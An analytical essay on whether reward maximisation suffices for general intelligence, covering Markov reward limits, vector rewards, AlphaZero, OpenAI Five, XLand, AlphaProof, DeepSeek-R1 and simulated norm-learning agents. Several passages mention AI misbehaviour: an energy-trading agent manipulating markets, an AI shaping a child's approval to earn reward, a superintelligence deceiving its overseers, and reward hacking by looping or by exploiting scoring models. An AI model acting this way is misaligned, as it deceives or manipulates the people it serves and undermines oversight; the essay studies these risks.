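*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly when a Markov reward can express tasks that involve several objectives or attitudes to risk, and finds that in most cases it can't. It finds the same for what it calls modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does, such as always being able to return to the starting point. People care a lot about such possibilities. Someone may want to be free to leave a job they never leave, or want an AI to have an off switch that nobody ever uses. A reward for what actually happens doesn't distinguish a working switch that nobody uses from a broken one, unless the designer has arranged for the agent's observations to show whether the switch works.

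### Two goods and one number

Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent several objectives, because a designer can weight each one and add them up. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that a weighted sum rules out some good compromises. They favour vector rewards, which are lists with a separate number for each objective.

Suppose, for example, that three policies bring an animal different amounts of food and water, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If food has weight $w$ and water has weight $1-w$, the policies score

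$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

One of the two weights is at least a half, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced policy, though only that policy keeps the animal alive. Scoring each policy by the amount of its scarcer good gives 0, 0 and 4, so a rule that maximises this score does select the balanced policy.

Averages can be misleading here. An animal that tosses a coin to choose between the extremes gets (5, 5) on average, which is more of both goods than (4, 4), but it always ends up with no food or no water. If a designer averages each good across the outcomes and then scores the policy by the scarcer one, the coin toss gets 5 and ranks above the balanced policy, which gets 4. The coin toss gets 0 if the designer instead takes the scarcer good in each outcome and then averages.

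Silver's side can fairly reply that the scores 0, 0 and 4 are themselves single numbers. A designer could give the animal its score as a reward at the end, and maximising that reward would lead to the balanced policy. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, not against a single reward as such. To reward the animal along the way, the designer would need to account for what it has already eaten and drunk. If it has had 3 units of food and 2 of water, another unit of water raises its score by 1 and another unit of food adds nothing. This is no problem if the animal can sense its own hunger and thirst, because they are then part of its current situation.

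The same reply applies to much of the evidence that Vamplew and colleagues take from biology. They argue that the brain has no single reward signal. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal, and the chemical dopamine signals unexpected reward rather than reward itself. They compare the brain's valuations to a common currency whose exchange rates keep changing. This is a problem for fixed weights, but a single reward function can give more reward for food when the animal is hungry. Drives that an animal couldn't trade off against each other would be stronger evidence, but an animal can only do one thing at a time, so it must settle such conflicts somehow.

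Vector rewards can help an agent adapt faster when priorities change. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner has a baby and now cares more about quiet than about spotless counters. A robot that had learned about noise and dirt separately could adjust almost immediately. One that had learned only from a combined score would first have to find out which actions were noisy. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry.

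### Would several rewards be safer?

Vamplew and colleagues' other main argument is about safety, and it would still apply if a single reward could produce general intelligence. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), a short summary of their case, they call building an AI aligned with human values a "far more important task" than building general intelligence, and say a single reward won't be enough to achieve that alignment. They consider the pebble collector dangerous because it would maximise one quantity without limit. They also describe software that trades a household's solar power. If its reward is low bills, it may learn to bluff or manipulate the market, which its owner wouldn't want.

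Silver's side could answer that the designer should add a penalty for manipulation to the reward, or let people reward the agent according to how they feel about its conduct. They could also point out that a list can have the same omissions as a single number. If nobody thinks of manipulation, it won't be on the list, and an AI that maximised both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that maximised only paperclips. The AI could also still hack the reward for any item on the list.

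The better argument for using a list of scores is that people can inspect and change it. If a self-driving car reports only a total score, its owner can't tell whether it saved time by driving dangerously. Separate scores for travel time, energy and expected harm would show this. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system should learn good policies for many possible trade-offs, so that an overseer can choose a policy, review the results and switch to another. They give the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it could detect that it is uncertain and ask a person or shut down.

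An engineer can get some of these benefits by recording the separate scores while still training the system on their sum. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or be too complicated for them to understand. Their proposal makes mistakes easier to find and correct while people still can, but it doesn't give the system good values.

### What the existence of a reward settles

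The formal results suggest that a single number can express more than critics often assume, but only if the designer can decide what the agent remembers. The results are not a decisive objection to reward for those who stress social learning. Most of the counterexamples to Markov reward no longer apply once the situation includes the right facts about the past. Incomparable goods and conflicting majorities are still a problem, but an AI that learns its values from people has the same problem, because it also has to choose.

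In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation for preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. They list other notations, such as limits, strict priorities, logical formulas about time and small computer programs, and most of these can express goals that a Markov reward can't. But reward is easy to calculate with, and many existing algorithms rely on it.

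We may learn very little from knowing that a reward exists. For instance, one reward function for being a good person gives the agent 1 whenever it does what a good person would do in its situation, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write this function down without already knowing what a good person would do in every situation. Bowling and colleagues also start from a complete ranking of possible histories, and their theorem doesn't provide a way to get one. Designers struggle to decide even small things, such as how much to penalize a robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

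The ranking must also stay fixed, while people's values change as they learn from others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from pursuing a set objective. Similarly, a child will one day care about things she can't yet imagine. A designer could reward an AI for whatever the child turns out to approve of, but the AI might then get more reward by influencing what she approves of.

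Even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee that an agent adopted the aim it describes, as the CoinRun experiments showed. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward can rank policies in the right order, but their proof doesn't cover what an agent learns from that reward.

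## Has reward maximisation produced broad intelligence?

"Reward is Enough" makes the practical conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error from one reward, in a complex enough world, will pick up many abilities that nobody rewarded. Several well-known systems are partial tests of this. They differ in how broad their abilities were and how much their designers supplied besides the reward.

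### Learning from play

AlphaZero had the simplest reward, based only on the result of each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games to study. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. In chess, it discovered on its own the twelve openings most popular among people, and it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program.

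DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games in those four hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess couldn't play Go. The designers also supplied the search method and the other parts that Roitblat listed. They had to define the reward too. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that the end of a game of Go isn't always clear-cut, so the designers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply to any final position.

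AlphaZero is strong evidence that a very sparse reward can produce superhuman skill, but weak evidence that it can produce broad intelligence, because playing chess doesn't require language, hands or knowledge of the world outside the game.

OpenAI tried a richer game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units, and a game involves about 20,000 decisions per player. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called OpenAI Five, which trained over ten months and beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of those.

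Its designers supplied much more than AlphaZero's did. The reward had 21 components, which team members chose from their own knowledge of the game. A win was worth 5, for example, and a death cost 1. Scripts decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. The designers also set how far each player shared in its teammates' rewards. If a player earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar{\rho}$, the player received

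$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

where $\tau$, which they called team spirit, was between 0 and 1. Suppose one player earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With a team spirit of 0.5, that player receives 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. With a team spirit of 1, everyone receives 0.2. "Reward is Enough" predicts that cooperation will emerge because it pays, but here the designers partly decided how well it paid.

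Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. To their surprise, the system learned to beat a hand-written program consistently and to coordinate fights late in the game. This supports the conjecture better than the victory over the champions does, since coordinated fighting emerged without a reward of its own. However, Mathewson quotes OpenAI as saying that the system trained "an order of magnitude slower", or about ten times slower, and somewhat levelled off in the middle. If the slowdown were the same at full scale, ten months of training would become more than eight years.

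A system that plays one complicated game is still narrow. DeepMind's XLand project, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), aimed for breadth by training agents in a simulated three-dimensional world where software generates new landscapes and games. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives a description of its goal and a reward of 1 for every step at which it satisfies the goal. After about 700,000 training games, the best agent earned a reward at least once in every test task that a person could solve, though all of those tasks were new to it. It could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

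Scoring at least once is weak evidence, because an agent can do it by standing in the right place for an instant during a two-minute task. The agent's average score on 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand is better evidence. It was at least 65% of the highest possible score.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of tasks had failed. To get these results, the designers added a procedure that kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, a network built around the structure of the goals, and an early phase in which the agent had to achieve a goal and then undo it. They also trained agents in groups, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, and had each generation learn from the best agent of the previous generation. Removing the task-choosing procedure from the later training cut one measure of performance by about 65%. Without that procedure or the undoing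 phase in the early training, the agent learned nothing useful.

XLand shows that reward in a varied world can produce abilities that carry over to new tasks. But its agents had hundreds of thousands of different rewards, one for each game, so they are closer to Richens and colleagues' many-goal agents than to the pebble collector. Every task also used the same four object shapes. In a follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the agent kept its memory between attempts at a task, so it could learn from a failed attempt without retraining. That work also used a world the researchers had built.

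In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton admit that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. The simulations were closed problems with one exact reward, while real problems are open-ended and seem to have many vague rewards. Language models trained on human text could do a much wider range of tasks, and most of the field turned to them.

### Adding reward to human text

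AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, combines the two approaches. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained it to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It learned from reward only after these two stages, by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million problems.

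AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for each step of a proof, so shorter proofs earned a higher return. When a proof split into separate parts, only the longest part counted. If two parts needed 3 and 5 more steps, the return from that point was −5, which favoured dividing problems evenly.

Silver and Sutton understate the human share of the same training. They describe it as exposure to around a hundred thousand human proofs, followed by a hundred million that AlphaProof generated itself, but they leave out the 300 billion tokens and the source of the problems. AlphaZero could generate all its practice from one starting position. Because mathematics has no equivalent, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, making about 80 versions of each on average.

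Learning from reward still made a large difference. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a short search, while earlier versions couldn't match that even with a far longer one. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate program for geometry, it earned a silver medallist's score. It needed two to three days for each problem, training on variants of the problem during that time, and it solved neither of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof worked within a known library of concepts, and that inventing new ones is a further step.

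The Chinese company DeepSeek began with a more general model, one that had only learned to predict text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded this model for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and for laying out its responses in the required format. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, up from 15.6% before the reward training. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although the researchers had not rewarded it for either.

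This is the best example so far of useful habits emerging from a reward for something else. The training method also shows why they could emerge. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes similar answers more likely in future if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 each while the others earn 0, ignoring the reward for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

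A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before reward can teach it to solve that problem reliably. An untrained network producing random text would almost never solve one. Even the first two trained models that DeepSeek tried, both much smaller than the one that later succeeded, were too weak to improve meaningfully.

R1-Zero was also less general than one might expect from its scores. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and its training did little to improve its ordinary writing. DeepSeek produced the publicly released R1 model by also training on examples of readable reasoning and using rewards from other models that estimated how helpful and harmless a response was.

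### What the text contributed

The model behind R1-Zero had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reward training could then select the good ones and improve them.

They also tested whether a model could improve without having read the output of other reasoning models. They used reward to train a small mathematics model that predated the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while a conventionally trained version of the same model scored 7.9%. So reward can improve a model in ways it didn't copy from an earlier reasoning model.

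In another comparison, imitation did better than reward. A medium-sized model trained on reward scored 47.0% on the AIME, while one trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. But R1 had developed its way of reasoning largely through reward. The comparison shows that imitation is a good way to pass on an ability, but it doesn't show how the ability first developed.

Many researchers suspect that reward training mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has, much as Roitblat argued that reward can only select. They can test this by giving the original model more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The original model solved all 29 when it was given 64 attempts at each.

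In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places in a small model's solutions where reward training made a difference. The training had raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions again, but whenever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model start each solution with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% on its own.

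These findings can make reward's contribution look smaller than it is. In that experiment, 4% of a typical solution is about 250 tokens, and a different choice at any one of them can change everything that follows. Solving a problem once in many attempts is also a weak kind of ability, since even a program that typed at random would eventually write any proof. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64, but its user would still have to work out which answer was right.

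The evidence is mixed on whether a better way of drawing answers from the original model could replace reward training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, matched reward training on some tests by favouring the answers to which the original model assigns the highest probability. But Zhang and colleagues found that this method gave no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems.

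Reward training may also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts at each problem, their mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of them and the reward-trained model solved 61.4%.

According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, the effect of reward depends on how hard the task is for the model. Reward mostly helps the model select better answers on tasks it can already do, and may build new abilities on tasks at the edge of its competence. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. It also means that the model's abilities depend heavily on human text, which determines where that edge is when reward training begins.

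### Is there a ceiling on human data?

Silver and Sutton accept that human text gave language models their breadth, but they think it also limits them. They worry, as in "Reward is Enough", that imitation yields mostly what people already know rather than new theorems or technologies. They add that developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will.

Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when people reward an AI by judging its actions in advance. Suppose an expert rates cake recipes by reading them. An AI that learns from these ratings will never discover a cake that sounds unpleasant but tastes wonderful. Silver and Sutton recommend grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as whether the people who ate the cake enjoyed it. Lean also gives AlphaProof a grounded reward, because it checks whether a proof is valid, regardless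 of whether a mathematician likes it.

They also argue that an AI trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's physics. Neither could correct its mistakes by reading more from the same period. People corrected such mistakes by making hypotheses and running experiments.

The example works well for physics, where new facts have to come from outside. It is less convincing for mathematics, where a new theorem follows from things people already know. A system that has read the books and combines their ideas well may be able to prove a theorem that appears in none of them. So the fact that human data doesn't contain new discoveries doesn't by itself prove that a model trained on that data can't make any.

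In 2026, models trained on human text and with reinforcement learning solved major open problems in mathematics. This supports one part of Silver and Sutton's argument, that AI can go beyond what people know when it doesn't only imitate them. Silver and Sutton also expect experience to dwarf human data eventually, but these models still started from human text.

The proofs alone don't show how much training on text and training with reward each contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train the same network with text only, with reward only and with both, then test all three versions on the same problems. The developers of the earlier systems credit both kinds of training. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof's initial training on text an "essential foundation" for learning from a much smaller number of formal proofs. Guo and colleagues think that going beyond human intelligence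 may require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reward maximisation, because a computer can check the result. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. When another model scores the output, the model in training tends to find ways to exploit the scoring, so DeepSeek used such rewards only briefly, near the end of R1's training. For now, a language model's ability at such tasks probably comes more from human text than its mathematical ability does.

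### Two companies betting on experience

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has hired several of his former DeepMind colleagues to pursue learning from experience. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, worked on XLand and will oversee the company's scientists. Another, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will try to automate some of its own research. Kahn's September 2026 report covers the company's staff, investors and a deal for computing power with Google Cloud, but mentions no experimental results.

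Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his collaborator Khurram Javed. Constantin reports that Sutton thinks current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. He was more optimistic a year earlier, when he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already powerful enough for the breakthroughs they expected. If Sutton is now right, a company could spend heavily on computing power and still fail because nobody has found the right learning algorithm.

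### What would decide it

The broadest systems so far didn't get their breadth from a single reward. XLand's agents got it from hundreds of thousands of goals in a world designed for variety, and R1-Zero got most of it from human text. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because none of these systems pursued one reward over a long period in a world as rich as ours. But the conjecture remains a prediction, and its best evidence comes from narrow settings.

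A decisive experiment would start with an untrained network and no recorded human text. The agent would spend a long time among people, tools and difficult problems. It would be rewarded only for something with no direct connection to language or reasoning, such as keeping its battery charged. Researchers would then test it for abilities they had never rewarded, such as holding a conversation or planning a journey through an unfamiliar town. If it had those abilities, and agents with quite different rewards developed them too, the conjecture would be hard to deny, even if the agents' aims were bad.

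A failure would be harder to interpret. Defenders could always say that the world wasn't rich enough or the learning algorithm wasn't powerful enough, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on the world, the tests and the amount of experience.

They would also have to agree on what counts as human data. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although much of its experience involves people. An agent that found a library and read every book in it would be doing something close to what language models do in training, except that it would have to discover for itself that reading was worthwhile. Developers make that decision for language models.

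Researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment in a world like XLand. Stooke and colleagues found that their agent often improved sharply on a new task after about 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. Researchers could train agents that each had one fixed goal, such as keeping a purple sphere near a black pyramid, and then give them the same 30 minutes of training on new tasks. If they did nearly as well as the agent trained on 700,000 games, that would be direct evidence that one reward can produce general abilities. If they did no better than untrained agents, the variety of goals would be the more likely source of XLand's success.

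## Do socially learned values last in simulated agents?

After leaving home, many people keep to standards they learned from their parents. A child who behaved well only because her parents rewarded it would have no reason to continue. Researchers have built simulated agents to find out what a learner needs for its values to last. In a simulation, they can remove the teacher completely, and they know exactly what reward the agent receives.

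Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built one of the simplest versions, with one learner, one caregiver and one thing to learn.

### A caregiver who leaves

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a green square and three obstacles, all in random places. It can turn on the spot without penalty or move forward for a penalty of 0.045. An episode lasts 20 steps, and whenever the learner reaches the green square, the program shuffles the grid. The only reward for reaching the green square comes from the caregiver, who gives 0.4 each time.

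Rong and Kleiman-Weiner write the learner's reward at each step, which they call its utility, as

$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1-P) \cdot R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, which in this case is only a penalty for moving. $R_s$ is the social reward from the caregiver, and $P$ is 1 when she is present and 0 when she is away. $R_i$ is a reward that the learner generates for itself while she is away. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, $R_i$ is always 0.

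Suppose the green square is four forward moves away. With the caregiver present, the trip earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, ignoring the slight discount for delay. Without her it earns −0.18, while turning in circles earns 0. So once the caregiver has gone, an ordinary learner does best to stop going to the green square.

The ordinary learner became good at the task over 6,000 episodes with the caregiver, but its performance quickly fell to zero after she left. The learner was adapting correctly to a world in which the trip no longer earned a reward, rather than forgetting.

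The agent gave up the task only because it was still learning. If the researchers had switched off learning when the caregiver left, it would have kept walking to the green square out of habit. So an agent's good behaviour just after its caregiver leaves is weak evidence that its values will last. A better test is whether the behaviour survives further learning.

### An internal copy of approval

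Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution gives the learner a second neural network, called the internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the rewards she gives. The second network trains on this record to predict her reward for any action in any situation, by minimizing its squared error. Most moves earn nothing from her, so a network that always predicted zero would nearly always be right. The researchers balanced the training examples so that the rare large rewards appeared often enough to prevent this.

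When the caregiver leaves, the model's predictions replace her rewards. If the model is accurate, it predicts a reward of 0.4 for arriving at the green square, and the four-move trip is worth 0.22 again. Over ten runs, learners with the model kept reaching the green square as often as learners whose caregiver stayed.

The reward model can also help in places the caregiver never saw. A new arrangement of obstacles can easily make a policy fail, because the policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. The reward model only has to detect that the learner has reached its destination. If it can still do that in the new place, the learner can use it to practise new routes alone.

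To test this, the researchers trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five for another 6,000 episodes, without the caregiver. They compared these learners with a "frozen" learner, which stopped learning when it left the easy grids, and an "oracle", which kept receiving the caregiver's true rewards. The score was the reward the caregiver would have given on 100 new episodes. Learners with the internal model scored higher than the frozen learner (p < 0.05), and their scores did not differ significantly from the oracle's (p = 0.32).

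A second test used a few five-obstacle grids that the researchers chose themselves. The internal model again beat the frozen learner (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from the oracle (p = 0.27). In one grid, divided into four rooms, every learner was already doing as well as it could. With ten runs of each kind, these tests could miss a modest gap between the internal model and the oracle, but they do show that the learner benefited from practising on its own.

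In another experiment, a second player, controlled by a simple program, tries to reach the green square, but a boulder blocks its only path. The learner can move the boulder, and the caregiver rewards it only when the other player reaches the square. After the caregiver leaves at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary learner stops helping, while the learner with an internal model keeps moving boulders, even in grids it has never seen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they help.

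### Too little time with the caregiver

The internal model's error fell roughly tenfold each time the number of rewards it learned from doubled. To see what a poor model would do, the researchers trained one on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose, but it reached the green square less often. It had found looping routes that never reached the square, because the model mistakenly rewarded some of the moves in them.

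Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.3 for stepping onto a certain empty square. Stepping on and off again carries a total penalty of 0.09, so each loop earns 0.21, nearly as much as a four-move trip to the green square. The learner can repeat the loop without finding its way around a new grid.

This is the same kind of positive reward cycle that Ho and colleagues found when people trained cartoon dogs, but with a different cause. Those teachers gave praise that a learner could profit from collecting repeatedly. Here the caregiver rewarded only arrival, so her feedback contained no profitable loops. The loop came from errors in the learner's copy of that feedback. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner classify this as reward hacking. No outsider could have corrected it, because by then the learner's reward consisted only of what it gave itself, minus the cost of moving.

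They conclude that a learner should become independent when the drawbacks of a little more feedback would outweigh the improvement. More time with the caregiver makes the learner's internal model more accurate, but it also takes up her time and delays whatever the learner could do alone.

### Reward from a different source

The learner in these experiments still maximises a single reward, although the study changes where that reward comes from after the caregiver has gone. Silver and colleagues could therefore accept all of the study's results.

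It also assumes much of what defenders of inborn rewards want to explain. The formula for $U$ counts the caregiver's approval as reward, and when she is away it counts the learner's predictions of her approval instead. In effect, the designers built in a fixed rule, "want whatever your caregiver would reward", and the learner worked out what that was. A different caregiver could have taught it to prefer another square, or to put boulders in people's way.

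The lesson was also very simple, because the caregiver wanted one thing, never made a mistake and never changed her mind. Real parents contradict each other, and they praise steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a more natural caregiver would reward the learner for moving the boulder, because it has then done its part in helping. But their learner would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid this, it would have to work out why the caregiver was pleased, as the learners do in Ho and colleagues' model of teaching.

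Within these limits, the study shows that an agent can keep a socially taught aim as it continues to learn, as long as it has an accurate record of what its teacher rewarded and its designers have made that record a source of reward.

### Norms in a group

Most people learn norms from a community whose members are also learning from one another. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) simulates such a group. Sixteen agents live in a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow, and they can replant a place in any colour. A colour grows faster when there is more of it. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for eating red berries and 1 for other colours, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for other colours. They would all gain from agreeing on a colour, but they have different favourites, and each would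 rather eat than plant.

Agents can punish one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 reward. Each agent uses a shared record of who punished whom, and in what situation, to train a classifier network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of another agent's recent behavior. An agent gains an extra 0.2 reward for punishing another when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses 0.4 for punishing otherwise. So the designers built in a motive to punish along with the group, but agents have to learn whom to punish.

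In 20 runs, groups with this motive planted more of a single colour and earned more than groups without it. The total amount of punishment stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used punishment.

But the agreed colour was sometimes blue, which nobody prefers. If a few agents planted blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers picked up the pattern and the group reinforced it. A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix of all three. If the agents share the berries, each gets a relative reward of 1.33 from the mix and 3 from an all-blue field. An all-red field would give 6 to the agents that prefer red and 3 to the rest. The group could therefore switch from blue to red without making anyone worse off, but an agent that starts planting red on its own is likely to be punished.

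The norms also lasted only because Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed number of steps, which froze each agent's idea of what the group disapproved of. When they let the classifiers keep learning in ten runs of a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. They suggest two possible reasons. Once everyone obeys a norm, the classifier sees no more examples of punishment and may lose the rule. Or agents may have accidentally punished others who were cooperating, which taught the classifiers to condemn cooperation.

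### Pointless rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, asked why societies have so many rules with no obvious use, such as rules about hats or hand gestures. Their agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1. By then an agent has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily tell which kind caused the loss. Agents that had to work this out alone never learned to avoid the poison.

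In another version of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo, and when an agent eats one, the others see it change colour. Anyone who then punishes that agent gains 15 points, and the punished agent loses 35. An agent that punishes an innocent one loses 20. Since an ordinary berry is worth 4, eating even a harmless taboo berry loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. Under this rule the agents learned to avoid the poison.

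A third version adds a "silly rule", a taboo on a second berry that is harmless. Every punishment lowers the group's total earnings by 20 points. Even so, the agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster, and the group earned more for a while in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues ran 15 populations under each set of rules and divided training into ten periods. The silly rule raised earnings significantly in three periods, or in two after correcting for ten comparisons.

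They attribute this to the extra practice in punishing that a second taboo provides, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender broke. An agent can learn what not to eat only after the others have become good at punishing. In line with this, populations that punished more early on later spent less time poisoned. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79), but with two it was weaker and could have been due to chance (−0.39). An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), also reports that some populations with a single taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while those with two didn't.

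Köster and colleagues supplied the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so their study doesn't explain where norms come from. They also tested what trained agents do when nobody is watching, by putting them alone in an otherwise empty room with one berry. The agents avoided the berry both when it was poisonous and when it was harmless but taboo.

The agents weren't learning during the test, which could explain why they seem to have internalised the rule. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner would also have looked faithful to its caregiver if someone had stopped its learning when she left. An agent that kept learning in a world without punishers would have good reason to start eating the harmless berry again, because the berry is worth 4 points and no punishment would follow.

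### Remembering what an expert did

People also pass on knowledge by showing one another what to do. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained agents to copy an expert in a three-dimensional world and continue after the expert had left. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. The order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, so with five spheres a random guess is right one time in 12. During training, an expert that knows the order is present only some of the time.

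To measure how much the agent takes from the expert, they compare its scores when the expert stays for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), leaves halfway ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the expert's own score $E$:

$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

An agent that can only follow matches the expert while the expert is present and scores nothing after it leaves, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 1.

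The best agents remembered what the expert had shown them. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested them over ten stretches of 900 steps, with the expert present only for the first, and the agents continued to do well for several stretches. In 1,000 trials, every circuit that an agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward. Like the number of fingers used in the sign of the cross, the direction was an arbitrary convention that the agents learned from whoever taught them.

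The agents learned to do this from ordinary reward, but only if they had a memory, an expert that came and went, and extra training that made them keep track of where the expert was. If any one of these was missing, they failed to carry on alone. Agents that trained without an expert didn't learn to look for the right order and stayed away from the spheres. In a small, simple world, agents that had learned to copy later learned to find the order by experiment, and became more efficient than the expert.

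This supports Silver and colleagues' view that an agent can learn to imitate because imitation brings reward, but it is much weaker evidence about values. The spheres still give reward after the expert leaves, so the agent has a reason to continue that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner lacked. The agent just remembers how to get something it already seeks. That memory lasts only within one episode, and the agent's network doesn't change during the test.

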